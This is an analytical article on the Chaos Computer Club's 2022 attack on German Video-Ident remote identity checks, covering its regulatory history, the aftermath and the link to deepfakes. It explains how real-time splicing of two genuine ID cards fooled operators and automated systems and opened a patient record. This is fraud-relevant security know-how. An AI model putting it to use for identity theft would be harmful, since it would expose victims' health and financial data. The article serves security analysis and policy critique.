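# The Chaos Computer Club's 2022 attack on Video-Ident identity checks

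## How Video-Ident works and why it was disputed before 2022

Video-Ident is a German form of remote identity check. A person shows their face and an identity document to the camera of a phone or laptop, and an operator or software judges from the live video whether the document is genuine and belongs to that person. Banks began using the method in 2014 so that new customers could open an account without going to the post office. By 2022 people were also using it to obtain legally binding electronic signatures and to open their electronic patient record (elektronische Patientenakte, ePA), which holds the medical data of people with statutory health insurance.

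Martin Tschirsich (2022) reported in *Praktischer Angriff auf Video-Ident* that he had passed Video-Ident checks under false identities by combining footage of genuine documents, without a deepfake. With the consent of the people concerned, he had opened a patient record and created qualified electronic signatures, which EU law treats as equal to handwritten ones. In August 2022 gematik, the company responsible for Germany's digital health network, stopped health insurers from using Video-Ident.

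Tschirsich wrote the report for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association that has been probing public computer systems since the 1980s. At the club's congress in December 2019, he and other members had already shown that outsiders could order the smartcards and devices that the health network relies on. Deutscher Bundestag's *Schwachstellen bei der Ausgabe von elektronischen Ausweisen und Komponenten der Telematikinfrastruktur* (2020), a set of questions from Green members of parliament with the government's answers, lists what they obtained: a doctor's card, a practice card, a patient's insurance card and a connector, the box that links a surgery to the network. The government replied that no medical data had been at risk, but it accepted the criticism. The weakness was in how the issuers checked applicants' identities, a task that Video-Ident performs remotely.

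### What happens in a session

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) divides an identity check into parts, and Tschirsich does the same. The checker has to establish that the document is authentic and unaltered, and to match the person to it, usually by comparing their face with the printed photo. In a remote check, both judgements depend on the channel that carries the picture, because neither the person nor the document is in the room with the checker.

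The most detailed rules for an operator-led session are in *Circular 3/2017 (GW)* (2017) from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. A trained employee must take the call in a room with restricted access. The system must assign calls unpredictably, so that a fraudster cannot steer a case to an accomplice. The customer agrees to the recording, then tilts the identity card in front of the camera so that its holograms and colour-changing inks react to the light. The operator must confirm at least three security features, picked at random from different categories. Software recalculates the check digits in the machine-readable zone (the block of characters on the back of the card) and compares the zone with the printed data. The customer must also give the card's full serial number.

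BaFin foresaw that someone might tamper with the video image. The operator therefore asks the customer to cover a part of the card, chosen at random by the system, with a finger and to move a hand across their face. A crude overlay tends to become visible at these moments, for instance by appearing on top of the finger, so the operator enlarges stills and looks for flaws along the edges.

The operator compares the customer's face with the photo on the ID and asks questions in a varying order, partly to find out whether the customer is acting under pressure or has been tricked. Finally, the customer types in a one-time number sent by text message or email. If the light or the connection is too poor for these checks, the operator must end the call.

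Software can do some or all of the work. *Wenn der Softbot menschliche Identität bestätigt* (2017) describes both options. Pohlmann, Frintrop and colleagues wrote it while developing such a system at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences. In their semi-automatic version, the program reads the text on the card, looks for holograms and compares the face with the photo, while a human reviews the results and decides. In the fully automatic version, the program also guides the customer and makes the decision. This makes the service cheaper and easier to expand, because adding capacity requires more computing power rather than another trained employee in another closed room. The researchers thought a machine was incorruptible and better at spotting swapped letters, but that a human was more likely to notice that a customer was being threatened. They favoured combining the two, and some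 regulated sectors did not permit full automation at the time.

### What a camera can and cannot show

A modern identity card protects itself with features that are hard to copy, and many of them do not survive the trip through a webcam. Pohlmann and colleagues sorted the 23 security features of the German identity card by how well an examiner can check them on video:

| Checkable on video | Features |
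|---|---|
| Fully (3) | colour-changing ink, the card's logo, the machine-readable zone |
| Partly (6) | holograms, the Kinegram over the photo, the tilting laser image |
| Not at all (14) | among others: raised surfaces, ultraviolet print, microprinting, fine line patterns (guilloches), laser engraving, the security thread |

An examiner on a video call cannot touch the ID card, and checking its ultraviolet print or microprinting requires a special lamp or a magnifying glass. Of the remaining features, the machine-readable zone offers little protection against a careful forger because the rule for computing its check digits is public. Video-Ident therefore relies heavily on the holograms, but the examiner can confirm only that something appears in the right place when the card tilts, not that the hologram is real.

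BaFin was more optimistic. Its 2017 list of features that an operator may rely on includes microlettering, guilloches and the security thread, all of which Pohlmann and colleagues put in the bottom row. Tschirsich likewise says that a video image does not show microprinting or guilloches. BaFin did require a picture sharp enough to show such fine structures, so the disagreement may be over the quality that customers' cameras and connections deliver in practice. Pohlmann and colleagues called camera quality the method's biggest challenge.

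Their article also gives the best argument for Video-Ident over an in-person check. A post office or bank clerk could feel the card and hold it up to the light, but usually just copies down the details. Video-Ident operators check IDs full-time and are trained to do it. On this view, their thorough check of fewer features may be better than a clerk's quick look at the physical card, where every feature can be checked.

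The comparison leaves out who controls what the examiner sees. A clerk at a counter handles the card itself, while a Video-Ident examiner sees video that the person being checked produces with their own camera and device. Tschirsich points out that the examiner cannot prevent manipulation of that video and can only try to spot it afterwards. The end-to-end encryption that BaFin requires stops third parties from altering the video in transit, but a fraudster is the sender and can alter it before it is encrypted. A forger at a counter also has to turn up in person with a physical fake and risks arrest, whereas a failed attempt online may have few consequences for the attacker.

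### From bank accounts to patient records

Video-Ident began with a legal interpretation. German anti-money-laundering law required extra care when a bank identified a customer who was not present. In March 2014, BaFin published the Finance Ministry's interpretation that a customer and an employee on a video call are "face to face" despite the distance, so the extra duties did not apply. Deutsche Post, whose PostIdent service offered the obvious alternative of identification at the counter, launched a video version in May 2015.

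In June 2016 BaFin restricted the method to banks and required every customer to also make a reference transfer from an existing account, according to *Germany*, a note by the law firm CMS. It soon suspended the new rules, officially to give firms time to adjust. PayTechLaw's *BaFin pulls back on plans to modify administrative practices on video identification* (2016) expressed some doubt about that explanation. The circular of April 2017 dropped both restrictions and opened the method to all firms under BaFin's supervision that money-laundering law obliges to identify customers. But it also introduced stricter security requirements for the session, which a working group had drawn up with the BSI's participation. By 2019 the industry was telling the government that it carried out several million video identifications a year.

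In June 2018 the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) also recognised Video-Ident as a way of identifying applicants for a qualified electronic signature, and in April 2021 it issued an order covering automated checks. The BSI agreed both times, which is hard to reconcile with what it was saying elsewhere about the method.

The health system was the last to adopt Video-Ident. gematik allowed insurers, until further notice, to identify patients by Video-Ident without a human operator. Tschirsich's report dates this approval to 19 January 2019 in its bibliography and January 2021 in its timeline. The later date is almost certainly correct, because the approval concerns section 336 of the fifth book of the Social Code, which the Patient Data Protection Act introduced, and the government's answers to the Bundestag in February 2020 still describe that Act as a ministry draft. By the time of Tschirsich's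 attack, 29 of the 30 largest statutory insurers offered Video-Ident for access to the patient record, and the other one skipped the legally required identity check.

### The case against the method

The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) objected almost from the start. In the activity report for 2013 and 2014, the commissioner called it "more than questionable" whether video inspection could equal direct contact, since an examiner could not clearly recognise holograms as genuine over a video link. In the report for 2017 and 2018, the BfDI rejected the method on the grounds that secure identification depends on the integrity of the data on the document, and a video channel does not allow a full check of the document. The BfDI's *29. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, which covers 2020, presents the matter as a decision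 of principle with effects on many sectors. The BfDI now considered Video-Ident unlawful under data protection law where identification has to meet a very high level of assurance, as with health data.

In a 2017 experiment for the BSI, the Institute of Visual Computing at the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences held a forged card, in the simplest case a plain colour print, up to a camera and used software to lay computer-generated holograms over it in the video. The experiment needed only standard components. The BSI concluded that Video-Ident could not withstand even a "moderate" attack potential, a standard rating that combines the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. Under the BSI's guidelines, a method that fails at that level does not qualify for "substantial" assurance.

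The researchers later dealt with the finger test too, a safeguard that BaFin's rules relied on. They trained a neural network on synthetic images to recognise which parts of the card a finger was covering, and their software then drew the holograms only on the visible parts. This was a laboratory demonstration, so it does not show how often such a fake would get past a working operator.

In February 2019 the BSI told the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* that fraudsters could trick Video-Ident, and advised against using it. In January 2021, the month of gematik's approval, the BSI described Video-Ident as fundamentally unsuitable for protecting health data.

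### Why it stayed in use

The government set out its position in July 2019, in *Video-Ident-Verfahren bei Finanzdienstleistungen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2019). It knew of the BSI's research, but the firms, the police and the Financial Intelligence Unit, which collects reports of suspicious transactions, had not told it of any case in which someone had manipulated the video stream to commit fraud. BaFin had looked at accounts opened by Video-Ident and found no such manipulation either. In the known fraud cases, criminals had deceived people about the purpose of the call, and the victims had then identified themselves properly. The government did not count these cases against Video-Ident because the same deception is possible with any method of identification. It also regarded the BSI's warning as only a reply to a press enquiry, not a formal warning under the law.

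This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the same answers, the government said that providers did not report fraud attempts to it. It also said it had no figures on how many attempts had succeeded or failed, or on fraud at the counter for comparison. A successful manipulation would also look like an ordinary identification in the records. The Financial Intelligence Unit noticed a cluster of fraudulently opened accounts at German online banks in 2018 and 2019, and it later wrote that Video-Ident had considerable potential for misuse, but its reports do not establish that anyone had tampered with the video.

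Providers argued that such attacks cost too much to be worthwhile. IDnow, a large German provider, told a conference in 2018 that digital manipulation required expensive preparation, and in 2021 the industry associations Bitkom and VATM called it "currently not an economically sensible attack". They had a point, since a criminal who can talk a victim into a genuine identification doesn't need to pay for video software. The BSI, which Tschirsich quotes, countered that most of the expense falls on the first attempt, and that repeating the attack takes comparatively little money or skill. The target's value also matters, and a patient record may justify effort that a new current account does not. Some providers also said they had already built in countermeasures against the attacks demonstrated for the BSI, though Tschirsich complains that they offered no proof.

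Much of the disagreement was about the standard of proof. Under the BSI's guidelines, a method is unfit for a given level of assurance once someone has found a relevant, reproducible attack. The government wanted evidence of actual fraud. BaFin also faced a simpler question than the BfDI, because money-laundering law recognises only "suitable" procedures and does not grade them by assurance. Video-Ident had been accepted as suitable for opening bank accounts before it was used in health care, where the BfDI was asking for a very high level of assurance.

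BaFin's review, due by 2020 under the 2017 circular, came out in mid-2022. BaFin decided to keep Video-Ident as a "bridge technology", a phrase that the law firm Freshfields reads as an admission of the method's shortcomings. The government had used the same term in 2019, when it was counting on wider use of the eID. This online function of the identity card proves the holder's identity with the card's chip and a PIN. Pohlmann and colleagues had cited an estimate that only a third of cards had it switched on. New cards had come with it activated since 2017, but older ones would stay in circulation for years.

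## How the attack worked and what it achieved

The recombination attack needs at least two genuine identity documents of the same type. While the person being checked holds one up to the camera, software replaces part of its image with the matching part of the other, live, before the video reaches the provider. The examiner sees a single card made up of pieces of two real ones.

Tschirsich describes two versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker holds up another person's card, and the software covers the printed photo with the photo from the attacker's own card. The name, date of birth and card number on screen still belong to the other person, but the photo shows the attacker. In the second, the attacker holds up their own card and changes a detail unrelated to the face, such as the address.

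The documents an attacker needs depend on the goal. To invent a new identity, for instance to launder money, the attacker can use their own card and any others of the same type. To take over a real person's identity, the attacker needs cards that together contain that person's details. The simplest way is to get hold of the victim's card for a short time. Tschirsich mentions finding a lost card or gaining access to an employee's card at work.

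When Tschirsich's software copied the photo from a real card, it also copied the hologram above it, so he did not have to generate any holograms, unlike the researchers in the BSI's 2017 experiment.

The attack altered the photo on the card and left the live face unchanged. It was therefore not a deepfake, which would have altered the live face to match the photo. Tschirsich complains that studies of remote identification, including one that the EU's cybersecurity agency published in January 2022, regularly overlook attacks on the document.

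### Why the checks failed

Checking a hologram on video relies on forgers being unable to reproduce how it changes as the card tilts. This may stop a printed fake, but the recombined picture contained real holograms.

The German identity card shows the holder's portrait a second time, as a hologram, so a card with a swapped photo shows two different people. That mismatch should have exposed the forgery unless the attacker replaced the second portrait too. Tschirsich found that replacing the second portrait was unnecessary in practice, because providers checked that a hologram was present in the expected place but paid little or no attention to what it showed.

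Tschirsich calls the weaknesses of Video-Ident inherent. This finding only partly supports that, because a provider could start comparing the two portraits immediately. The argument for an inherent weakness is that the attacker controls the whole picture, including the second portrait, so a stricter comparison would make the attack harder but not impossible.

Comparing the machine-readable zone with the printed data is meant to catch a forger who changes one but not the other. An attacker who changed the name would also have to change part of the zone. But in the tests Tschirsich changed only the photo, the address or both, and the zone on a German identity card contains neither.

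BaFin's finger test assumes that an overlay will appear on top of the finger. The BSI's researchers had used a neural network to get round this, but Tschirsich needed only simple colour separation, the principle behind a film studio's green screen. The software used it to distinguish the finger from the card and left the area covered by the finger unaltered. BaFin's other test of this kind, moving a hand across the face, can only expose a manipulated face, so it cannot detect this attack.

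Operators also check randomly chosen security features and vary their questions, which makes it hard to use a prerecorded video. But the attack software altered the picture in real time, so the attacker could follow any instruction the operator gave.

The comparison of face and photo worked as designed but still accepted the attacker, because it relies on the photo belonging to the rest of the card. After the swap, the attacker's face matched the attacker's photo, and more accurate face recognition would only have confirmed the match with greater confidence. A liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment, would not have helped either, because the attacker was a real person on live camera.

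The BSI's *Technische Richtlinie TR-03147 Vertrauensniveaubewertung von Verfahren zur Identitätsprüfung natürlicher Personen* (2018), a guideline for grading identity checks, had already described the underlying problem. A card and a face are normally separate pieces of evidence, and faking them takes different skills. On a video call both arrive in the same stream, so a person who can manipulate video can fake either. The guideline lists altering the card's photo to match the wrong applicant as a threat, and it requires checkers to detect combinations of several documents. Specialists therefore already knew the idea behind Tschirsich's attack, but he added evidence that it worked cheaply against commercial services.

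The attack got past automated checks as well as human operators. Software that looks for forged holograms or artificial faces would find neither in a recombined picture. In June 2022 Techniker Krankenkasse, a large health insurer, was telling its members that modern Video-Ident used AI to overcome the known weaknesses and could even offer better protection. Tschirsich quotes this claim and concludes from the attack that it was wrong in practice.

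In several cases, Tschirsich used the right of access under data protection law to obtain the images that the provider had recorded. In one case, the manipulation had left visible flaws in the images, but the provider had not detected the attack. Better software might therefore still detect the joins, but the tests contradict the claim that the products on sale in 2022 could already do so.

### The patient record

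The most serious test concerned the electronic patient record (ePA). The test subject had statutory health insurance, had consented to the attack and had not yet applied for an ePA. Tschirsich filmed the person's identity document beforehand and knew their insurance number.

Tschirsich used these to apply in the person's name for an ePA and for access to the insurer's online customer portal. The recombined document passed the insurer's automated identity check. He then used the portal to order a patient receipt, a statement of the treatment the insurer has paid for. The receipt named the doctors and other providers who had treated the person. He gave them permission to use the new ePA and asked them to upload their files.

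The attacker gained access to the target's redeemed prescriptions, sick notes, diagnoses and original treatment documents. None of this had been in an electronic patient record (ePA) before the attack, because the target didn't have one. People who had never signed up were therefore also vulnerable, since an attacker could open a record in their name and get their doctors to fill it.

About 73 million people in Germany had statutory health insurance and were entitled to an ePA, and nearly all the large insurers offered Video-Ident for access to it. According to the club's press release, *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident* (erdgeist, 2022), Tschirsich could in principle have opened any insured person's record.

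Tschirsich reports opening only one person's record, at one insurer, and he had that person's card and insurance number. An attacker would need the number and suitable documents for every further victim, which makes the method more useful to a hostile ex-partner or a curious colleague than to a criminal who wants thousands of records. In the version tested, someone also had to get close enough to the victim's card to film it. *Konnte bisher noch nie gehackt werden*, a December 2024 conference talk by Kastl and Tschirsich, describes the attack as possible remotely, but that is true only of the identity check itself.

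### Signatures, other providers and a leak

The number of providers Tschirsich tested is not entirely clear. He writes in his report that he defeated the systems of "more than six" providers inside and outside Europe. Later, after describing the patient-record test, he writes that he demonstrated the attack against six further providers. The press release gives the total as six different solutions. If the provider in the patient-record test is counted separately, the total is seven, which fits both statements in the report but not the press release.

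Tschirsich also created qualified electronic signatures under a false identity. A victim of such an attack could face a contract they never signed. Tschirsich does not say how many signatures he created or what he signed. erdgeist mentions opening bank accounts and applying for credit as common uses of Video-Ident, but neither writer says that Tschirsich did these things.

While testing a service with human operators, he also found a data leak that exposed documents customers had signed, including consumer loan agreements. Besides names, addresses and dates of birth, such agreements list a person's employer, income, rent, maintenance payments and remaining debts. The recombination attack did not cause the leak, and a perfect identity check would not have prevented it. The leak shows that identification firms can hold much more information about their customers than a picture of an identity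 card.

Tschirsich carried out all the attacks without warning the providers, and always with the consent of the people whose identities he used. He reports that every attack succeeded and that those responsible for the checks noticed none of them. The access he had gained was still open when he published, even where he had explicitly warned those responsible about the risk and the specific scenario.

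These results undermine the government's argument that it knew of no fraud involving a manipulated video stream. At least six manipulations had succeeded without anyone reporting them, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Tschirsich cites providers' own fraud rates of 5 to 10 per cent, mostly the work of repeat offenders, but these rates can only include fraud that somebody noticed. The tests are not evidence that criminals were already using the method.

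The volunteers' consent may also have made detection less likely. A real victim might complain about an unexpected letter from the insurer or an unfamiliar contract, but Tschirsich's volunteers had no reason to.

Tschirsich also does not say how many attempts he made. This can matter under the BSI's guideline, which requires the assessor to compare an attack's success rate with a maximum set in advance if the attack works only some of the time, rather than reproducibly. Success against at least six providers suggests that this attack was reproducible, but nobody can calculate its success rate without the number of attempts.

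### How much effort the attack took

Tschirsich accepts that any identity check can be beaten with enough effort. The important measure is the attack potential, which the BSI assesses using five factors from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security. An assessor awards points for each factor and adds them up. The relevant grades, in ascending order, are "enhanced-basic", "moderate" and "high".

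| Factor | Tschirsich's assessment | BSI's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One to two weeks | Preparation and execution both count |
| Expertise | Expert knowledge assumed | Lay people can install and operate software; specialist training counts as "proficient", research-level knowledge as "expert" |
| Inside knowledge | None needed, as everything was public | A provider's secrecy about its methods does not raise the rating |
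| Access | Easy to moderate | Easy if any person's document will do, usually moderate if it must be a particular person's |
| Equipment | Cheap consumer electronics, red watercolour and open-source software | "Standard" if shops sell it, "specialised" if standard components need individual configuration or integration |

Tschirsich grades the attack "enhanced-basic" overall. A method must withstand attacks up to and including that grade to qualify for normal assurance, the lowest of the BSI's three levels, and "moderate" attacks as well to qualify for substantial assurance. Video-Ident therefore fails both levels by his reading of the guideline. Good face recognition cannot make up for the weak document check, because the BSI grades an identity check by its weakest part.

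Tschirsich rated his own attack, which is an obvious objection to the rating. He was at least cautious about expertise, since he believed that lay people could carry out the attack with instructions but assumed, without proof of this, that it took expert knowledge. How to rate the equipment is more debatable. Everything was cheap and easy to buy, but combining it took individual work, and an assessor could rate the combination as "specialised" under the BSI's guidance. Tschirsich publishes only the overall grade, not the points for each factor, so readers cannot tell how close the attack came to "moderate".

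If the correct grade were "moderate", only one of his two conclusions would be affected. Video-Ident would still fail substantial assurance, as the BSI had in effect been saying since 2018, but this attack would no longer rule out normal assurance. His more striking claim, that Video-Ident misses even the lowest level, therefore depends on a rating that outsiders cannot fully check.

Tschirsich goes further and says that Video-Ident also misses the minimum requirements for "low", the bottom level under EU rules. This does not follow from the rating alone. The BSI designed its normal level so that any method that reaches it also meets the EU's "low" level, but a method could fall short of the German level and still meet the EU one.

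Kastl and Tschirsich later estimated that the attack took about a week of work, roughly in line with the earlier estimate. They put the 2019 attack on how the health network's cards were issued at about an hour. By that measure, Video-Ident was far from the easiest way into a patient record, although a week's work is little deterrent when the data is valuable enough.

Tschirsich expected his publication to further reduce the time and skill an attack required. Under the BSI's guideline, a completed identity check normally keeps the assurance level it had at the time, even if attacks become easier afterwards. An exception can apply if it emerges that easier methods were already known or in circulation. That exception arguably applies here, because Tschirsich found everything he needed in public sources. He recommended repeating earlier identifications by a suitable method, depending on the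 risk and on how much protection the data needed.

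## How authorities and companies responded

Tschirsich's report is dated Monday, 8 August 2022. The authorities that supervise the affected providers learned of the problem at the start of that week, according to erdgeist's press release. The CCC went public on Wednesday, 10 August. By then gematik had banned Video-Ident until further notice in the telematics infrastructure, Germany's digital health network.

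### What stopped and what carried on

After the ban, people could no longer use Video-Ident to get access to the ePA or electronic prescriptions. The ban applied to all providers, whether or not Tschirsch had tested their systems. Bitkom, the digital industry association, complained that people who wanted these services now had to go to a branch of their insurer or to a post office. They could also use the eID if they had activated it and knew their PIN.

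Outside the network, health insurers also run online branches, customer portals like the one Tschirsich had entered. Insurers went back to in-person and post-office checks for these portals too, according to *Volle Flexibilität* (2022), a press release from Nect, a Hamburg company that sells automated Video-Ident.

gematik has no say over banks, and in finance Video-Ident carried on, as BaFin had decided shortly before. In May 2024 the provider IDnow was still identifying bank customers by video under BaFin's 2017 circular, as the company explained in IDnow's *Stellungnahme im Rahmen des Referentenentwurfs des Bundesministeriums der Finanzen* (2024), its comments on a draft regulation.

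### The club's demands and Bitkom's objection

The CCC wanted Video-Ident to end wherever misuse could do irreparable harm, with health data as its main example. It also asked those responsible to decide what to do about the identities they had already checked this way. Tschirsich suggested replacing Video-Ident with electronic identity documents or in-person checks.

The CCC also made the more far-reaching demand that operators prove their systems were secure, instead of leaving outsiders to expose the flaws. Operators would have to undergo regular independent tests under real attack conditions and give evidence for every claim about a countermeasure. Tschirsich pointed to a gap in the BSI's own guideline, which allows a method to reach "substantial" assurance without independent tests, although assessors must consider how easily someone could manipulate the document and work out how often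 the check would accept a false one. He also called for EU-level rules, because providers from other member states can offer their services in Germany.

erdgeist raised a further objection that better fraud detection would not remove. The eID can release only the details a service needs. Video-Ident shows the provider the card and the person's face, so it hands over biometric information even when the service only needs a name and an address.

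Bitkom's chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, called the ban a disservice to patients. He said gematik should have worked out solutions with the providers it suspected, and should immediately readmit those without security holes. He did not consider the eID a practical alternative yet, because too few people had activated it and others lacked their PIN or did not know how the process worked. He therefore expected the ban to delay the ePA, whose adoption was already slow.

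The two sides largely agreed about the eID. erdgeist also called it a flop that hardly anyone used, even after ten years. Figures IDnow gave in 2024 support this view, but they also show that reluctant users were only part of the problem. The eID accounted for about 1.5 per cent of identifications among IDnow's German banking and finance clients, many of which did not offer it. Among those that did, the share was 15 per cent.

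Bitkom's case for readmission was weaker, because it depended on someone being able to tell which providers were secure. Without independent tests, gematik would have had to rely on the providers' own assurances, which the attack had just discredited. It also had little time, because instructions for the attack were published only about two days after the first warning to the supervisors.

Bitkom was right that the ban had real drawbacks and that it also affected companies nobody had shown to be vulnerable. Still, a blanket ban was easier to defend for patient records than it would have been for current accounts, because nobody can undo the leak of a diagnosis the way a bank can refund stolen money. The harder problem was how a provider could be allowed back. Tschirsich himself observed that there were no reference values on which to base an approval procedure, so even a company with a secure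 product had no agreed test to pass.

### IDnow says it caught the attack

In its 2024 comments, IDnow wrote that the CCC had targeted its operator-led product, and that both its staff and its software had detected the attack and marked the identification as fraud. It said the attack had fooled only the providers of fully automated checks, and took this as proof that a check needs a human in a live conversation. In IDnow's system, the employee and the software must each approve the customer, and the employee does not see the software's result, so they cannot rely on it.

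IDnow's account is hard to reconcile with Tschirsich's report that every attack succeeded unnoticed, including against at least one service that used a human operator. IDnow may not have been among the providers he counted, or it may have caught a different attempt, perhaps one made after publication. It supplied neither a date nor a record of the case. It also had a commercial reason to tell the story this way, since it was trying to persuade the finance ministry to include live conversation with an employee in the rules for partly automated checks.

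IDnow's fraud statistics better support its argument for human operators. "Social fraud", in which criminals trick or recruit people into identifying themselves with their own documents, made up 76 per cent of the attacks it had recorded. An employee can question these customers, whereas software alone has few signs of fraud to detect because the person and the document are both genuine. Another 15 per cent of the attacks involved stolen documents belonging to someone who looked similar, and 9 per cent involved forged documents. These figures exclude any video manipulation that went undetected.

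### The partial return to health care

On 1 December 2022 Nect announced that health insurers could again use its automated Video-Ident to register members for their online branches. The first insurers were to switch it back on before the end of the year. Nect wrote that this "has now been confirmed" but did not say by whom, so the announcement is not evidence of an official decision. gematik's ban remained in place for the health network, and Nect had anyone registering for an ePA use the eID instead.

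Nect said it had added protection against the known attacks. One feature, "Put Your Face Here", was meant to protect the video of the identity card from manipulation, and another to detect presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera something false. Nect described the first as certified under eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identification and signatures, but published no test results against Tschirsich's method.

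Tschirsich had gone through the online branch to reach the ePA, so the distinction between the portals and the ePA was less reassuring than it looked. Requiring the eID for the ePA blocked the last part of that route, but someone who got into the portal under a false identity might still be able to order the victim's patient receipt, which is itself sensitive.

gematik next relaxed its rules in August 2025, when it allowed insured people to order the PIN for their health card through "Nect Ident with ePass", which combines automated video with data read from the identity document's chip. Later that year it approved the same method for creating a HealthID, the digital identity that opens the ePA and the e-prescription app. Biometric Update's *Nect brings biometric identification to German healthcare system* covered the second approval in December 2025. Classic Video-Ident, which does not read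 the chip, remained prohibited in health care.

heise online's *eHealth*, an interview with Nect's chief executive, Benny Bennet Jürgens, gives some details of the approval. Jürgens said that gematik had assessed the method on the basis of the BSI's guideline, although the BSI itself considered the method not yet fully verifiable and had not formally reviewed it. The method works only in Nect's app, because attackers can more easily feed a fake camera picture into a browser. Employees must also review 4 per cent of all cases, including some that the software has rejected.

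Many insurers had meanwhile gone back to sending activation codes by post. Jürgens, who was selling a biometric check, argued that a letter is easier to intercept than such a check is to defeat. His general point is still fair, since a ban on one method improves security only if its replacement is better. The ePA also had other weak points. Kastl and Tschirsich later listed an attack through wrongly installed connectors, demonstrated in December 2020, that took about a day and opened every record shared with the affected practice.

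### Electronic signatures

Tschirsich had also obtained qualified electronic signatures under a false identity. Even so, German authorities approved a further evaluation phase at the end of 2023, in which people could use Video-Ident to apply for a signature certificate, according to heise online's *BSI and ANSSI warn against VideoIdent for the EU digital wallet*.

The contrast with health care is hard to explain by the possible damage alone, since the victim of a forged signature may not learn of it until a creditor writes to them. One practical difference was that a German ban would not have stopped people from buying certificates from providers in other EU member states, which is why Tschirsich had asked for European rules.

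### The draft regulation for bank accounts

In money-laundering law, the government tried to replace BaFin's circular with a regulation. The legal basis was not solid. Tschirsich cited a Federal Court of Justice decision that called for the original identity document, not an electronic copy, in legal transactions where identity is especially important, including those covered by money-laundering law. The law also lets the finance ministry approve further methods by regulation, with the interior ministry's agreement, and the finance ministry's draft is dated 20 March 2024.

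The draft kept much of the circular but added new conditions. Firms could use Video-Ident only if they offered customers the eID on equal terms. The video needed a resolution of at least 1280 by 720 pixels at 25 frames per second. Employees had to attend training on deception and technical attacks at least once a year. The draft also allowed partly automated checks and trials of fully automated ones.

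The dispute was mainly about identity documents. The draft specified which security features a document must have and how the examiner must check them. IDnow calculated that the new conditions would rule out about three quarters of the documents it accepted for Video-Ident. In 2023, customers used a German passport or a foreign document in 35 per cent of IDnow's identifications for the German financial sector, and these customers could not simply switch to the German identity card's eID.

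| Requirement in the draft | IDnow's objection |
|---|---|
| A hologram or similar structure in the area of the photo | Excludes almost 19 per cent of the documents it uses |
| Embossing or another personal entry that can be felt | Excludes 52 per cent, including German documents |
| A second portrait on the document | Excludes 26 per cent |
| Comparison of the second portrait with the other photos | Portrait often too small, too imprecise or not fully visible |
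| Examination of the document's surface | Unclear how to do this without touching it |

The fourth requirement would have addressed the providers' failure to compare the two portraits on the German identity card, a weakness Tschirsich had exploited. IDnow said that this comparison was practically impossible on video, even for German documents. If so, providers could not have fixed the problem in 2022 just by telling staff to look more closely. IDnow's objection supports Tschirsich's claim that the weakness is inherent in the method, although IDnow drew the opposite conclusion and asked the ministry to keep the 2017 standards.

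IDnow's other arguments deserve more sympathy. The company wrote that the full set of checks was unworkable even with the document in hand, and that to its knowledge not even the police carried them out. It also pointed to France, where the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and the police had vetted a long list of acceptable documents, many of which would have failed the German test. Banks elsewhere in the EU could therefore have kept signing up German customers by video with fewer restrictions than German banks. IDnow suggested that firms try the eID first and use video only if that failed.

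Other companies and associations stated their positions in the Lobbyregister, the Bundestag's public register of lobbying. The Association of German Banks asked to keep Video-Ident under the 2017 circular, according to its entry (2024). Deutsche Post proposed five changes in its entry (2024), including simpler checks of security features. According to another entry, the draft would amount to an unintended ban and pre-empt EU law. In its entry (2024), the Institute of Public Auditors, by contrast, welcomed the plan to give an established method a legal basis.

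The March 2024 draft had apparently still not become law in the summer of 2026. In June, the identification company WebID registered it as the subject of its lobbying, according to Lobbyregister's *Austausch zu kommenden Anforderungen deutscher und europäischer Geldwäsche Regulierungen* (2026). WebID said it wanted to understand which methods of remote identification the law would allow. In July, IDnow's Lobbyregister entry still contained its request for changes to the rules on documents.

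BaFin's 2017 circular appears to remain the standard for banks in late 2026. Other businesses with duties under money-laundering law, such as estate agents, answer to state or local authorities, which disagree about Video-Ident. Landeshauptstadt Mainz's *Merkblatt GwG Digitale Identifizierungsverfahren* (2025), a leaflet from the city of Mainz, explains how to use Video-Ident in line with the circular. Two months later, Bavaria's interior ministry declared that businesses under its guidance may not use the procedure until further notice, in Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern's *Anlage 1* (2025).

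### European rules and the digital wallet

This patchwork of rules will end on 10 July 2027, when the EU's money-laundering regulation begins to apply directly in all member states, according to the German Federal Bar's guidance for lawyers (BRAK, 2025). Wirtz and Raab (2026), of the law firm Bird & Bird, expect electronic identification that complies with eIDAS to become the standard. Firms will be able to use video only in justified exceptional cases and under stricter technical requirements than before, which would make Video-Ident a fallback in banking, where it began.

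One such electronic means is the EU digital identity wallet, an app for proving one's identity online. Member states have committed to providing it by the beginning of 2027. Before people can use a wallet, somebody has to verify their identity and link the app to them, possibly by video. A fraudster who passed this check under another person's name could then pose as that person wherever the wallet is accepted, even if every later check worked correctly.

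The BSI and ANSSI addressed this risk in a joint paper in 2025, which heise online summarised. They wrote that enrolment must meet the high assurance level of the revised eIDAS rules. They said video checks were popular because people could use them anywhere, at any time, but were "fundamentally susceptible" to repeatable, scalable and invisible attacks. The agencies mentioned forged documents, AI-generated identities, and attackers who gain complete control over the transmitted information. They saw a considerable advantage in comparing a face with the photo stored in a document's chip, but many countries do not legally allow service providers to read it.

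The two agencies called for common European testing, certification and standards rather than a ban, and said that they were working on these in the European standards bodies. This is close to what the CCC had demanded in 2022, but the tests have been slow to arrive. In the late 2025 interview, Jürgens said that the BSI could not yet formally review Nect's method because the test catalogues were unfinished and the testing bodies unaccredited.

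## What the case means for identity checks in the age of deepfakes

The CCC's attack did not use AI-generated faces, which the BSI and ANSSI warned about in 2025 and which are probably the better-known threat today. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, write that one public photo of the victim, an ordinary graphics card and a few minutes of setup are enough to swap a face in live video. People easily confuse this with the CCC's recombination attack because both alter the video during the call. But they alter different parts of it, so a provider that stops one may still be open to the other.

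### Document, face and video channel

A fraudster can attack the document, the live face or the channel that carries the video. The recombination attack altered only the document. In a face swap, the fraudster holds up a victim's card, and software makes the fraudster's face in the video match the photo.

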